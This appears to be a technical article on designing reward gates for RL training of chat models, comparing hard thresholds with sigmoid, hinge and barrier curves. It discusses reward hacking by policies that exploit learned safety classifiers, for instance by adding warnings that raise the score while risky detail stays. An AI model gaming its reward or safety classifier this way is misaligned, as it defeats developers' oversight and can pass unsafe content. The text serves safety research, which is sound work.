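# Soft reward gates and the exploitation of the gating classifier

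## What a reward gate is and why designers soften it

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible output a probability. For a chat model, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. Developers usually want useful answers that contain nothing dangerous, and they often measure these two properties with separate models.

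A reward gate combines the two measurements by making one a condition for the other. Take a chat model whose answers each receive a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. A second learned model, the gating classifier, reads the same answer and returns a safety score $s$, here also between 0 and 1, where higher means more acceptable. The developers pick a threshold $\tau$, say 0.7, as the level at which an answer counts as acceptable. A hard gate pays the helpfulness score in full at or above the threshold and withholds it below:

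$$R_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } s \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } s < \tau \end{cases}$$

A soft gate replaces the switch with a continuous curve $g$ that rises with the score:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = g(s)\cdot h$$

Under the hard gate, an answer with $h = 0.8$ earns a reward of 0.8 if the classifier scores it 0.71, and nothing if the classifier scores it 0.69. Under a soft gate, it earns nearly the same reward in both cases.

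### Gates in published training runs

The simplest hard gate drops $h$ and rewards only the pass. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers built on the Qwen3 language models, tried a reward of 1 when the classifier labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. After training Qwen3-4B with this reward, an independent classifier rated almost all of its answers safe, but the model achieved this by refusing. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, its refusal rate without visible reasoning rose from 12.9 to 96.6 per cent. A second reward gave a helpfulness score to answers that passed, at most −5 to refusals and at most −10 to unsafe answers. With that reward, the refusal rate was 5.3 per cent, and the independent classifier still rated 98.1 per cent of answers safe.

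An early documented gate is the one in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models. Meta had trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and joined them piecewise:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a textbook hard gate, this one gives a failing answer its own safety score instead of zero, so the answer can still improve its reward by becoming a little safer. On prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw out unsafe answers, there is no threshold, and the safety score is always the whole reward. Any gate makes the same errors as its classifier, and here those errors were large. Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 to filter unsafe responses, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its own safety test set, so a little under half of the unsafe responses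 in that set scored above the threshold.

### Multiplying by a gate and adding a safety term

Designers can also add a safety term to the reward instead of gating it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) define the total reward as the helpfulness reward plus a weighted sum of features. Most of the features are a language model's estimates of whether a given statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology".

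When a reward adds helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, which multiplying by a gate mostly prevents. Suppose the reward is $h + 0.5s$. A helpful but dangerous answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ gets 0.95, while a safe refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 0.95$ gets 0.675, so training favours the dangerous answer. Under a gate with $\tau = 0.7$, the dangerous answer gets nothing or almost nothing, however helpful it is. Mu and colleagues addressed this problem in additive rewards by fitting the weights to synthetic comparisons, so that the total would rank good answers above bad ones. This works only for the kinds of answers the comparisons cover. A gate needs no such fitting, but when $h$ is close to zero, so is the product, and the safety score hardly affects the reward.

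A case of addition going wrong comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs and their failures. One of the runs trained a search agent on a plain sum: a correctness score plus terms for grounding answers in retrieved text, for economy of searching and the like. By step 1,000 the training reward stood at about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The agent was collecting the side payments without doing the expensive part. Changing the weights, in Verma's judgement, would only have moved the hole somewhere else. The repair was to let the side payments through only in proportion to correctness:

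$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot(\text{side terms}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$F_1$ measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 for a wholly wrong answer, 0.311 at an $F_1$ of 0.5 and 0.731 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. A short program computes this gate's score from a known answer, whereas a safety classifier is a learned model with no answer key, and its mistakes are harder to list in advance.

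### Three families of soft curve

The best-known soft gate in a deployed system has no threshold. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training OpenAI used in GPT-5. The reward in that training is $h \cdot s$, with both scores between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer has $s = 1$, a severe violation has $s = 0$, and borderline cases fall between. Multiplying by $s$ makes the gate curve a straight line. Designers who want to keep a threshold can choose from three main shapes.

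The sigmoid gate is $g(s) = \sigma(k(s-\tau))$. It gives half of $h$ at the threshold, close to zero well below it, and close to the full $h$ well above it. The constant $k$ sets the steepness, and as $k$ grows the curve approaches the hard gate.

A hinge penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the shortfall, $R = h - \lambda\max(0,\ \tau - s)$, and subtracts nothing once the score $s$ reaches the threshold $\tau$. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a penalty of this shape with a fixed $\lambda$, but they apply it to the policy's average harmfulness and not to each answer, because they argue that a limit on every answer would make the optimisation brittle. A harmful answer can therefore go unpenalised if enough harmless ones keep the average within the limit.

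The logarithmic barrier is $R = h + \mu\log(s-\tau)$, with a small positive $\mu$. It comes from constrained optimisation, where it keeps a solver inside the permitted region because the logarithmic term falls without limit as the score $s$ drops towards the threshold $\tau$. The logarithm is undefined at or below the threshold, so a designer needs another rule for answers that fail.

Only the sigmoid is strictly a gate, because it multiplies the reward. The hinge and the barrier add a term instead, but unlike a plain weighted sum, both are built around the threshold. The table gives the reward for an answer with $h = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.7$, taking $k = 20$, $\lambda = 4$ and $\mu = 0.1$.

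| Classifier score $s$ | Hard gate | Sigmoid gate | Hinge penalty | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.76 | undefined |
| 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Above the threshold, a higher score increases the reward under the sigmoid and the barrier, but not under the hard gate or the hinge.

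### Why designers soften

The usual reason is that a hard gate can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. How this happens depends on the training algorithm, and a common one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and rescales the rewards within the group:

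$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This rescaling is group normalization, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group fails a hard gate, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update (implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). The prompt also contributes nothing if every answer passes and earns the same $h$.

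Now put four failing answers through the sigmoid gate of the table, with $h = 0.8$ for each and scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. The rewards are roughly 0.014, 0.038, 0.095 and 0.215. Group normalization turns them into advantages of about −0.98, −0.68, +0.06 and +1.60. None of the four is acceptable, yet the update now has a direction, towards answers like the one that came closest. (The division by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences, a side effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes for prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.)

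The bad case happened in Verma's first serious run, where the task was beyond the model and the right-or-wrong reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Verma generally advises preferring continuous rewards wherever a program can grade quality, because a two-valued reward is flat except for a sudden jump. Verma also warns that a graded reward offers more ways to raise the score without doing the task. If correctness is near zero on almost every attempt, a correctness gate blocks all reward, and smoothing the gate does not help much because a sigmoid is also nearly flat far below its threshold.

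Designers can also address silent groups without softening the reward. The Qwen3Guard team kept hard rewards but generated eight answers to each prompt and discarded the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. For a model that never succeeds, Verma prefers a short round of supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

Designers also soften gates to reduce the effect of noise near the threshold. Classifier scores are noisy, and rewording an answer without changing its meaning can move its score from 0.69 to 0.71. That shift changes the reward by the whole of $h$ under the hard gate, but by only 0.08 under the sigmoid gate in the table. Verma similarly objects that hard gates on correctness change abruptly at the boundary and destabilise updates near it, and adds that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. Differentiability matters less than it appears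 to, because GRPO and its relatives treat the reward as a number attached to a sampled answer and never differentiate it. They benefit from a soft gate because it assigns different rewards to different failures.

Designers also soften the gate because some violations are worse than others. A hard gate treats an answer that is slightly too specific about lock-picking the same as a recipe for a nerve agent. Yuan and colleagues wanted penalties that grow with severity, and they report that their models made less severe mistakes than models trained to refuse. But their method changed the supervised stage as well as the reward, so the result cannot be credited to the soft product alone.

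A reward can also combine hard and soft elements. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) multiplies a graded score by a yes-or-no check on the answer's format. The graded score comes from a moderation service on harmful prompts and from a reward model on harmless ones. The reward model's score has no fixed range, so a sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

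All of these designs reward a measurement of the intended quality, not the quality itself. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving that quality, or while worsening it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces it to strong optimisation, which pushes a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data and on which the evaluator's scores are least reliable. Verma's search agent is an example in which the reward was a sum of hand-written terms. With a gating classifier, the corresponding failure is an unsafe answer that scores well.

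The standard brake is a charge for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log-ratio of the probability the policy gives an answer to the probability the reference gives it, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference. *Llama 2* set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and listed preventing reward hacking as one purpose of the penalty. GRPO puts the penalty in its loss function instead of the reward. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) observes that many implementations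 set $\beta$ to zero, which means nothing in their objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses the term "gate escape" for a policy whose harmful outputs move into the region where a safety judge is confidently wrong. The paper's gate is a confidence cutoff that sends doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge, rather than a reward gate, but the same danger applies to any reward that depends on a classifier's score. A hard gate gives the same reward for any score past its threshold. Many soft gates keep raising the reward, at least slightly, as the score climbs further, and the highest scores may belong to the safest answers or to the classifier's worst mistakes. There are three views on whether softening the gate changes how much the policy exploits the classifier. One is that it moves reward hacking onto the classifier by making a high score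 worth pursuing for its own sake. Another is that a soft gate with a ceiling reduces reward hacking. The third is that the choice of curve makes little difference, because the classifier became a target as soon as any reward depended on it.

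## The case that softening moves reward hacking onto the classifier

A soft gate can give more reward to a passing answer if its score is higher, so training favours whatever raises the score. But a learned classifier makes mistakes, and some of the features that raise its score do not make an answer safer. If exploiting those mistakes is easier for the policy than making its answers safer, it will tend to learn to exploit them first. Under a hard gate, a passing answer gains nothing from a higher score, so on this view the incentive to exploit the classifier ends once an answer passes.

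Many classifiers compute a raw score $s$, which can take any value, and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the gate is a sigmoid of $s$ with steepness $k = 2$ and threshold $\tau = 0$, which corresponds to a probability of one half. The reward is then $h\,\sigma(2s)$, where $h$ is helpfulness. Suppose a chat model's answer about cleaning chemicals has $h = 0.80$ and $s = 1$. Removing a risky detail would raise $s$ to 2 but make the answer less helpful. Keeping the detail and adding a paragraph of warnings would also raise $s$ to 2, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

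| Version of the answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward, hard gate | Reward, soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.705 |
| Risky detail removed | 0.70 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.687 |
| Warnings added, detail kept | 0.79 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.776 |

The hard gate gives the highest reward to the original, while the soft gate gives the highest reward to the version with warnings, which is no safer than the original. Both gates give the safer version the lowest reward.

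This result depends on the classifier giving the warnings as much credit as the deletion, which it could do even if it performs well on test data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation produces.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, give an example of errors that were much easier to exploit than the task was to do. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, and rewarded it only with the score from a process reward model, a learned model that grades the steps of a solution. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for about 43 per cent of the gain in reward. The language model learned to write elaborate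 but flawed reasoning for one grader and very little for another, which left few errors to find. Real progress on these problems was probably out of reach for so small a model, so almost any flaw in the grader was easier to exploit. The experiment shows that training can exploit a learned scorer's errors, but it had no hard gate for comparison, so it doesn't show that softening a gate makes this worse.

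The argument also depends on the gate being fallible, so it is weak for the smooth correctness gate on Verma's search agent, because that gate's score was based on a known answer.

### What each curve pays for a higher score

How strong the argument is depends on the marginal reward, the extra reward from a small rise in the score. For the sigmoid gate it is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s} = h\,k\,\sigma(k(s-\tau))\,\bigl[1-\sigma(k(s-\tau))\bigr]$$

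With $k = 2$, $\tau = 0$ and $h = 1$, the slope of the reward with respect to the score $s$ is 0.50 at the threshold, 0.21 at $s = 1$, 0.035 at $s = 2$ and 0.005 at $s = 3$. A small rise in score therefore adds about a hundred times less reward at $s = 3$ than at the threshold. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a sigmoid for its reward partly because the curve is steepest at its centre and levels off towards an upper bound.

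The hinge penalty $\lambda\max(0,\ \tau - s)$ gives the reward a slope of $\lambda$ below the margin $\tau$ and zero above it. Designers who want some safety to spare can set the margin above the acceptable level, so that the slope continues past that level. The logarithmic barrier has a slope of $\mu/(s-\tau)$, which shrinks as the score rises but never reaches zero. A plain linear term, $R = h + ws$, has a slope of $w$ at every score. The table compares the slopes for $h = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $w = 0.1$.

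| Score $s$ | Hard gate | Sigmoid gate | Hinge penalty | Log barrier | Linear term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.10 |
| 0 | jump | 0.50 | corner | undefined | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

Although the constants are arbitrary, the shapes of the gates matter. The case against soft gates is strongest for the linear term and the barrier, because both keep increasing the reward as the classifier score rises, without limit if the score is unbounded. It is weaker for a sigmoid far above its threshold and does not apply to a hinge above its margin.

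A ceiling on a gate does not help if a simple trick is enough to reach it. The same problem arises with capping the reward, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered as a remedy for reward hacking. A cap can remove the incentive to pursue rare strategies with enormous rewards, but it does not stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt from closing its eyes to earn the full reward.

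OpenAI used the linear gate $h \cdot s$ in GPT-5's safety training, with $s$ between 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to $s$ is always $h$, so a rise of 0.1 in $s$ adds as much reward between 0.9 and 1.0 as between 0.3 and 0.4. If $s$ is a probability, though, the same gate is a sigmoid function of the logit, the raw score behind that probability, because a large rise in an already high logit barely changes the probability. Whether a gate saturates therefore depends partly on which of the classifier's numbers the designer feeds into it.

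Multiplying by $h$ also makes the marginal reward larger for more helpful answers. At $s = 1$, the slope is 0.19 for an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and 0.06 for one with a helpfulness of 0.3. As training makes a policy's answers more helpful, a higher safety score therefore adds more to their reward. The slopes of the hinge, the barrier and the linear term do not depend on $h$.

### Trading quality against the safety score

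A multiplicative soft gate lets quality make up for a lower safety score. The gate pays 0.881 of the helpfulness at $s = 1$ and 0.982 at $s = 2$. The ratio of the two is 1.115, so the answer at 1 earns more than the answer at 2 as soon as its helpfulness is about 11.5 per cent higher. For small changes, the break-even rate is

$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{\partial g}{\partial s} = k\,\bigl[1-\sigma(k(s-\tau))\bigr]$$

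Offsetting a drop of 0.1 in the score takes about 10 per cent more helpfulness at the threshold, 2.4 per cent more at $s = 1$ and 0.05 per cent more at $s = 3$.

This trade may be harmless or even welcome if both answers are acceptable, but not if one passes the threshold and the other fails. A failing answer with a score of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.24. A curt answer that passes with a score of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.25 gets 0.22, so training favours the failing one. A hard gate would give them 0 and 0.25. The damage is limited because helpfulness cannot exceed 1. At $s = -2$ the reward is less than 2 per cent of helpfulness, so a failing answer beats only answers that are nearly useless.

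*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that blocking an action can work better than attaching a large negative reward to it, because a larger reward later can outweigh the penalty. But blocking requires people to understand which actions lead to unacceptable results.

*H²R* (2026) found a similar effect in mathematics. Its reward gives a correct answer a fixed amount plus a bonus for good intermediate steps, and gives a wrong answer nothing. When a softer gate let wrong answers earn credit for their steps, accuracy fell from 45.65 to 41.30 per cent. The share of wrong answers with a high step score, which the paper counts as reward hacking, rose from zero to 18.7 per cent. With no gate at all, accuracy was 39.13 per cent and the hacking rate was 34.2 per cent. Because the gate was a correctness check and not a learned classifier, the result illustrates how good steps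 can make up for a wrong answer, but does not show a policy fooling the gate.

A policy can also trade helpfulness for a higher safety score. Raising the score from 1 to 3 increases the reward by about 13 per cent if helpfulness stays the same, so the policy can give up as much as 11.7 per cent of its helpfulness without losing reward. If it raises the score through a superficial change that fools the classifier, the answer is slightly worse and no safer, but its safety score is much higher.

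### The parallel with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. People can also build an input from scratch to score as high as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did this with image classifiers. They mutated images at random, kept any that the network scored higher for some class than every earlier image, and repeated the process. With a network that recognises handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits to a person but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

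A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool when the search changed pixels individually. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59 per cent. A search that built images from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 rounds.

Many of the patterned images contained little more than the features that distinguish a class from others. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Repeating a feature often raised the classifier's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and that the region for a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region can then get a very high score without resembling any real member of the class.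 For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be text full of features typical of safe answers, such as warnings and advice to consult a professional, whatever else it contained.

The graded score drove the search to such extremes. If the search had stopped as soon as the network's confidence passed 50 per cent, nothing would have pushed it on towards 99.99 per cent. The parallel therefore counts against soft gates in particular.

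*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already warned that adversarial counterexamples could defeat learned reward functions, and described a learning system as in an adversarial relationship with its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the real game score collapsed.

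*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) goes a step further and trains an attacker on purpose. The attacker, called the Hacker, tries to get high scores from a reward model without being caught by a learned Auditor. Its reward is

$$R_\theta + \lambda_A \log A$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's language plausible. Apart from the symbols, this is the logarithmic barrier with its threshold at 0. A developer could write down this formula to keep answers acceptable, and here researchers use it to train a policy to evade a classifier.

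The parallel with attacks on image classifiers is loose in some respects. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel, whereas training can reinforce only the tricks that a policy happens to sample. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes more generally that an agent may not be free to feed any input to its reward model, and may have to bring that input about through its environment. The text must also keep a high helpfulness score, so gibberish that fools only the safety classifier gets little reward.

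Many attacks on classifiers also follow a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would change the score. A policy usually receives only the score. The lack of a gradient doesn't rule out exploitation, because Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search didn't use one, and Tiwari and colleagues' policies needed only to query the reward.

The KL penalty is a more serious difference, at least where developers use one, because the image experiments had no penalty for images that looked unlike photographs.

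Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared how often ordinary training and a deliberate attack exploit a reward model's errors. For the attack, they trained a policy to find answers that one reward model rated highly and a second rated poorly. Leading reward models gave high scores to some answers with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle. In a synthetic test, a stronger reward model stood in for human judgement, and an attack succeeded if the target model preferred the answer that the stronger model rated lower. The deliberate attacker succeeded on 99 per cent of prompts. An ordinary policy, trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results, succeeded on about 8 per cent. The attacker had an advantage, since the researchers generated four attacks for each prompt and chose the one on which the two reward models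 disagreed most. Even so, the gap suggests that knowing a classifier has many errors is little help in predicting how many of them normal training will find.

### Score differences that mean nothing

A related argument applies even when the policy does not fool the classifier badly. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reward model with continuous scores almost never gives two equally good answers the same score. Algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences between rewards, so they train the policy to pursue these differences too.

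Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several answers are correct, because the tournament has singles and doubles events. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won neither, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

Viswanathan and colleagues use two measures to separate useful differences from useless ones. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, which takes a limited number of levels, and let $r$ be the reward model's score. A tolerance $\epsilon$ sets how large a gap between scores has to be before it counts. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher:

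$$D(\epsilon) = P\bigl(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr)$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score the same, within the tolerance:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1 - P\bigl(|r(a)-r(b)| > \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. In the Wimbledon example, with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. Reward model benchmarks mostly test whether a model can tell good answers from bad, so a model can score well and still be highly oversensitive.

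The theorems start from a simple model in which the score is a linear function of true quality plus noise. The noise is spread evenly over a range just narrow enough that a worse answer never outscores a better one. With $\epsilon$ measured in units of the gap between neighbouring quality levels, the two measures for neighbouring levels are

$$D(\epsilon) = 1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

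At zero tolerance, this reward model ranks every good answer above every bad one, but its specificity is zero. A higher tolerance improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when $\epsilon = 2/3$. If there are only two quality levels, replacing the score with 0 or 1 at a threshold midway between them gives a perfect average of 1 at every tolerance.

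Viswanathan and colleagues also prove a version with Gaussian noise, where some bad answers outscore good ones. The discretised score still has the higher average at every tolerance below 1, but it is no longer better on both measures. When the gap between the two levels is twice the standard deviation of the noise, the paper's formulas give the raw score a discriminative ability of 0.92 and a specificity of 0 at zero tolerance, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the discretised score. Discretising therefore loses some real information, and its benefit in the average shrinks towards zero as the noise does.

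A hard gate discretises the safety score in this way. If all passing answers are equally safe, the score differences that a soft gate preserves among them are noise, and a policy trained on them learns the classifier's quirks. A saturating curve shrinks those differences but doesn't remove them. If some passing answers are safer than others, the differences carry information, and the two-level theorem no longer applies.

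A hard gate can also be oversensitive if its threshold is badly placed. In the version with evenly spread noise, a threshold in the middle of a group of equally good answers gives different rewards to half of all pairs from that group, and the rewards in each of those pairs differ by the full $h$.

The theorems describe how scores rank pairs of answers and do not model training. To connect ranking to training, Viswanathan and colleagues consider the case where the noise is easier to learn than true quality, which closely resembles the assumption that exploiting a classifier's errors is easier than achieving real safety. They also report training runs in which discretised rewards led to less reward hacking, though all the runs used the same base model and learning algorithm.

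## The case that a bounded soft gate reduces reward hacking

People who favour bounded curves agree that a policy will exploit a learned scorer when the reward for doing so is large enough, but they argue that the exploitable errors lie mostly at high scores. A low score usually reflects a real fault, so a policy that raises it tends to improve its answers. A very high score is more likely to come from features that the scorer overrates. A curve that rises early and then flattens therefore keeps the incentive to fix poor answers and removes most of the incentive to pursue extreme scores.

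Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to worry about high scores in particular. They study the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty. Up to a normalising constant, that policy gives each answer its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the learned reward. Let $r$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and let $q(r)$ be the true quality of answers with learned reward $r$. The policy's average quality is then

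$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(r)\,e^{r/\beta}\,dr}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The weight $e^{r/\beta}$ grows exponentially with $r$, so errors at high rewards matter far more than errors at low ones. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a learned reward that ranked the best answers in reverse gave acceptable results while the policy stayed near the reference, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved away. A learned reward that ranked only the top tenth of answers correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate distances from the reference.

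Under the same assumptions, suppose the reward stops rising at 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 1 per cent of answers with the highest learned scores make up 9.5 per cent of the policy's output without this ceiling and 3.3 per cent with it. With $\beta = 0.01$, the shares are 63 and 4.8 per cent. The ceiling keeps the share below 5 per cent however small $\beta$ becomes, because every answer above 0.8 earns the same reward. A hard gate at 0.8 would also do this, so the calculation supports ceilings of any shape and favours a soft gate only over rewards that keep rising.

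Zhang and colleagues draw a different practical lesson. They use detailed grading rubrics to make the reward more accurate at high scores, so that training can still tell excellent answers from good ones. A reward that is flat at high scores loses that distinction, but the loss is smaller in a safety gate than in a quality reward, provided that every passing answer is acceptable.

### Preference as Reward

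*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* makes the experimental case with a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). It starts from a reward model that has learned from pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. The usual statistical model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr)$$

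For each prompt, PAR also scores an answer from the reference policy and sets the reward to

$$R = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the difference $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ is near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest. A difference of 2 gives a reward of 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993, so going from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, but one works about as well. Using $\sigma(r)$ without the subtraction works much worse, because the raw scores may put the policy on a flat part of the curve from the start.

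The paper proposes two design principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The levelling off follows from the argument about high scores, while the bound has more to do with the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and the policy learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. Very large rewards make accurate prediction harder, and poor predictions lead to erratic updates.

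A theorem in the paper states that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. The loss curves are better evidence, since the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

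### Results with PPO

The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The KL penalty was weak ($\beta = 0.005$). The reward model agreed with held-out preference labels about 70 per cent of the time. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a reference judge (DeepSeek-V3) compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates in the table are corrected for answer length. On MT-Bench, the same judge graded two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

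| Reward | Formula | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | $r$ | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipping | $r$, limited to $\mu \pm s$ | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r - r_{85})$ | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are their running minimum and maximum, and $r_{85}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores.

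With the raw reward, the learned score kept climbing while the win rate fell almost to zero. One such model, when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, produced strings of technical-sounding nonsense about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Another, trained on different data, was asked to compare trip prices for the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it wrote a long description of Caribbean beaches without giving any prices.

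A separate test isolates the effect of a ceiling better than the table does. It used no sigmoid, only a linear reward capped at a fixed value, as in $\min(r, 5)$. Lower ceilings produced lower learned scores and higher win rates. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. This supports the claim that removing the incentive to exceed a certain score reduces reward hacking.

Clipping also limits the reward, but it failed completely, probably because its limits moved with the scores. The policy could raise the maximum reward by raising its scores. For example, if the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 2. If the policy then learns to score around 6 with the same spread, the ceiling rises to 8, and an answer that scores 8 earns 8 instead of 2. Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation did no better, with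 a win rate of 0.03 per cent.

Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but its output always stays between 0 and 1. Each new record score widens the scale, so an extra point adds less to the scaled reward. This kept the win rate up for one pass through the data, but it fell in a second pass, while PAR's stayed high.

The log-sigmoid result is some evidence against the idea that levelling off at high scores is what matters. The log-sigmoid has almost the same slope as the sigmoid at high scores, yet the model trained with it ended roughly where it began. The two curves differ most for poor answers, where the sigmoid flattens and the log-sigmoid keeps falling without limit.

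### The shifted sigmoid

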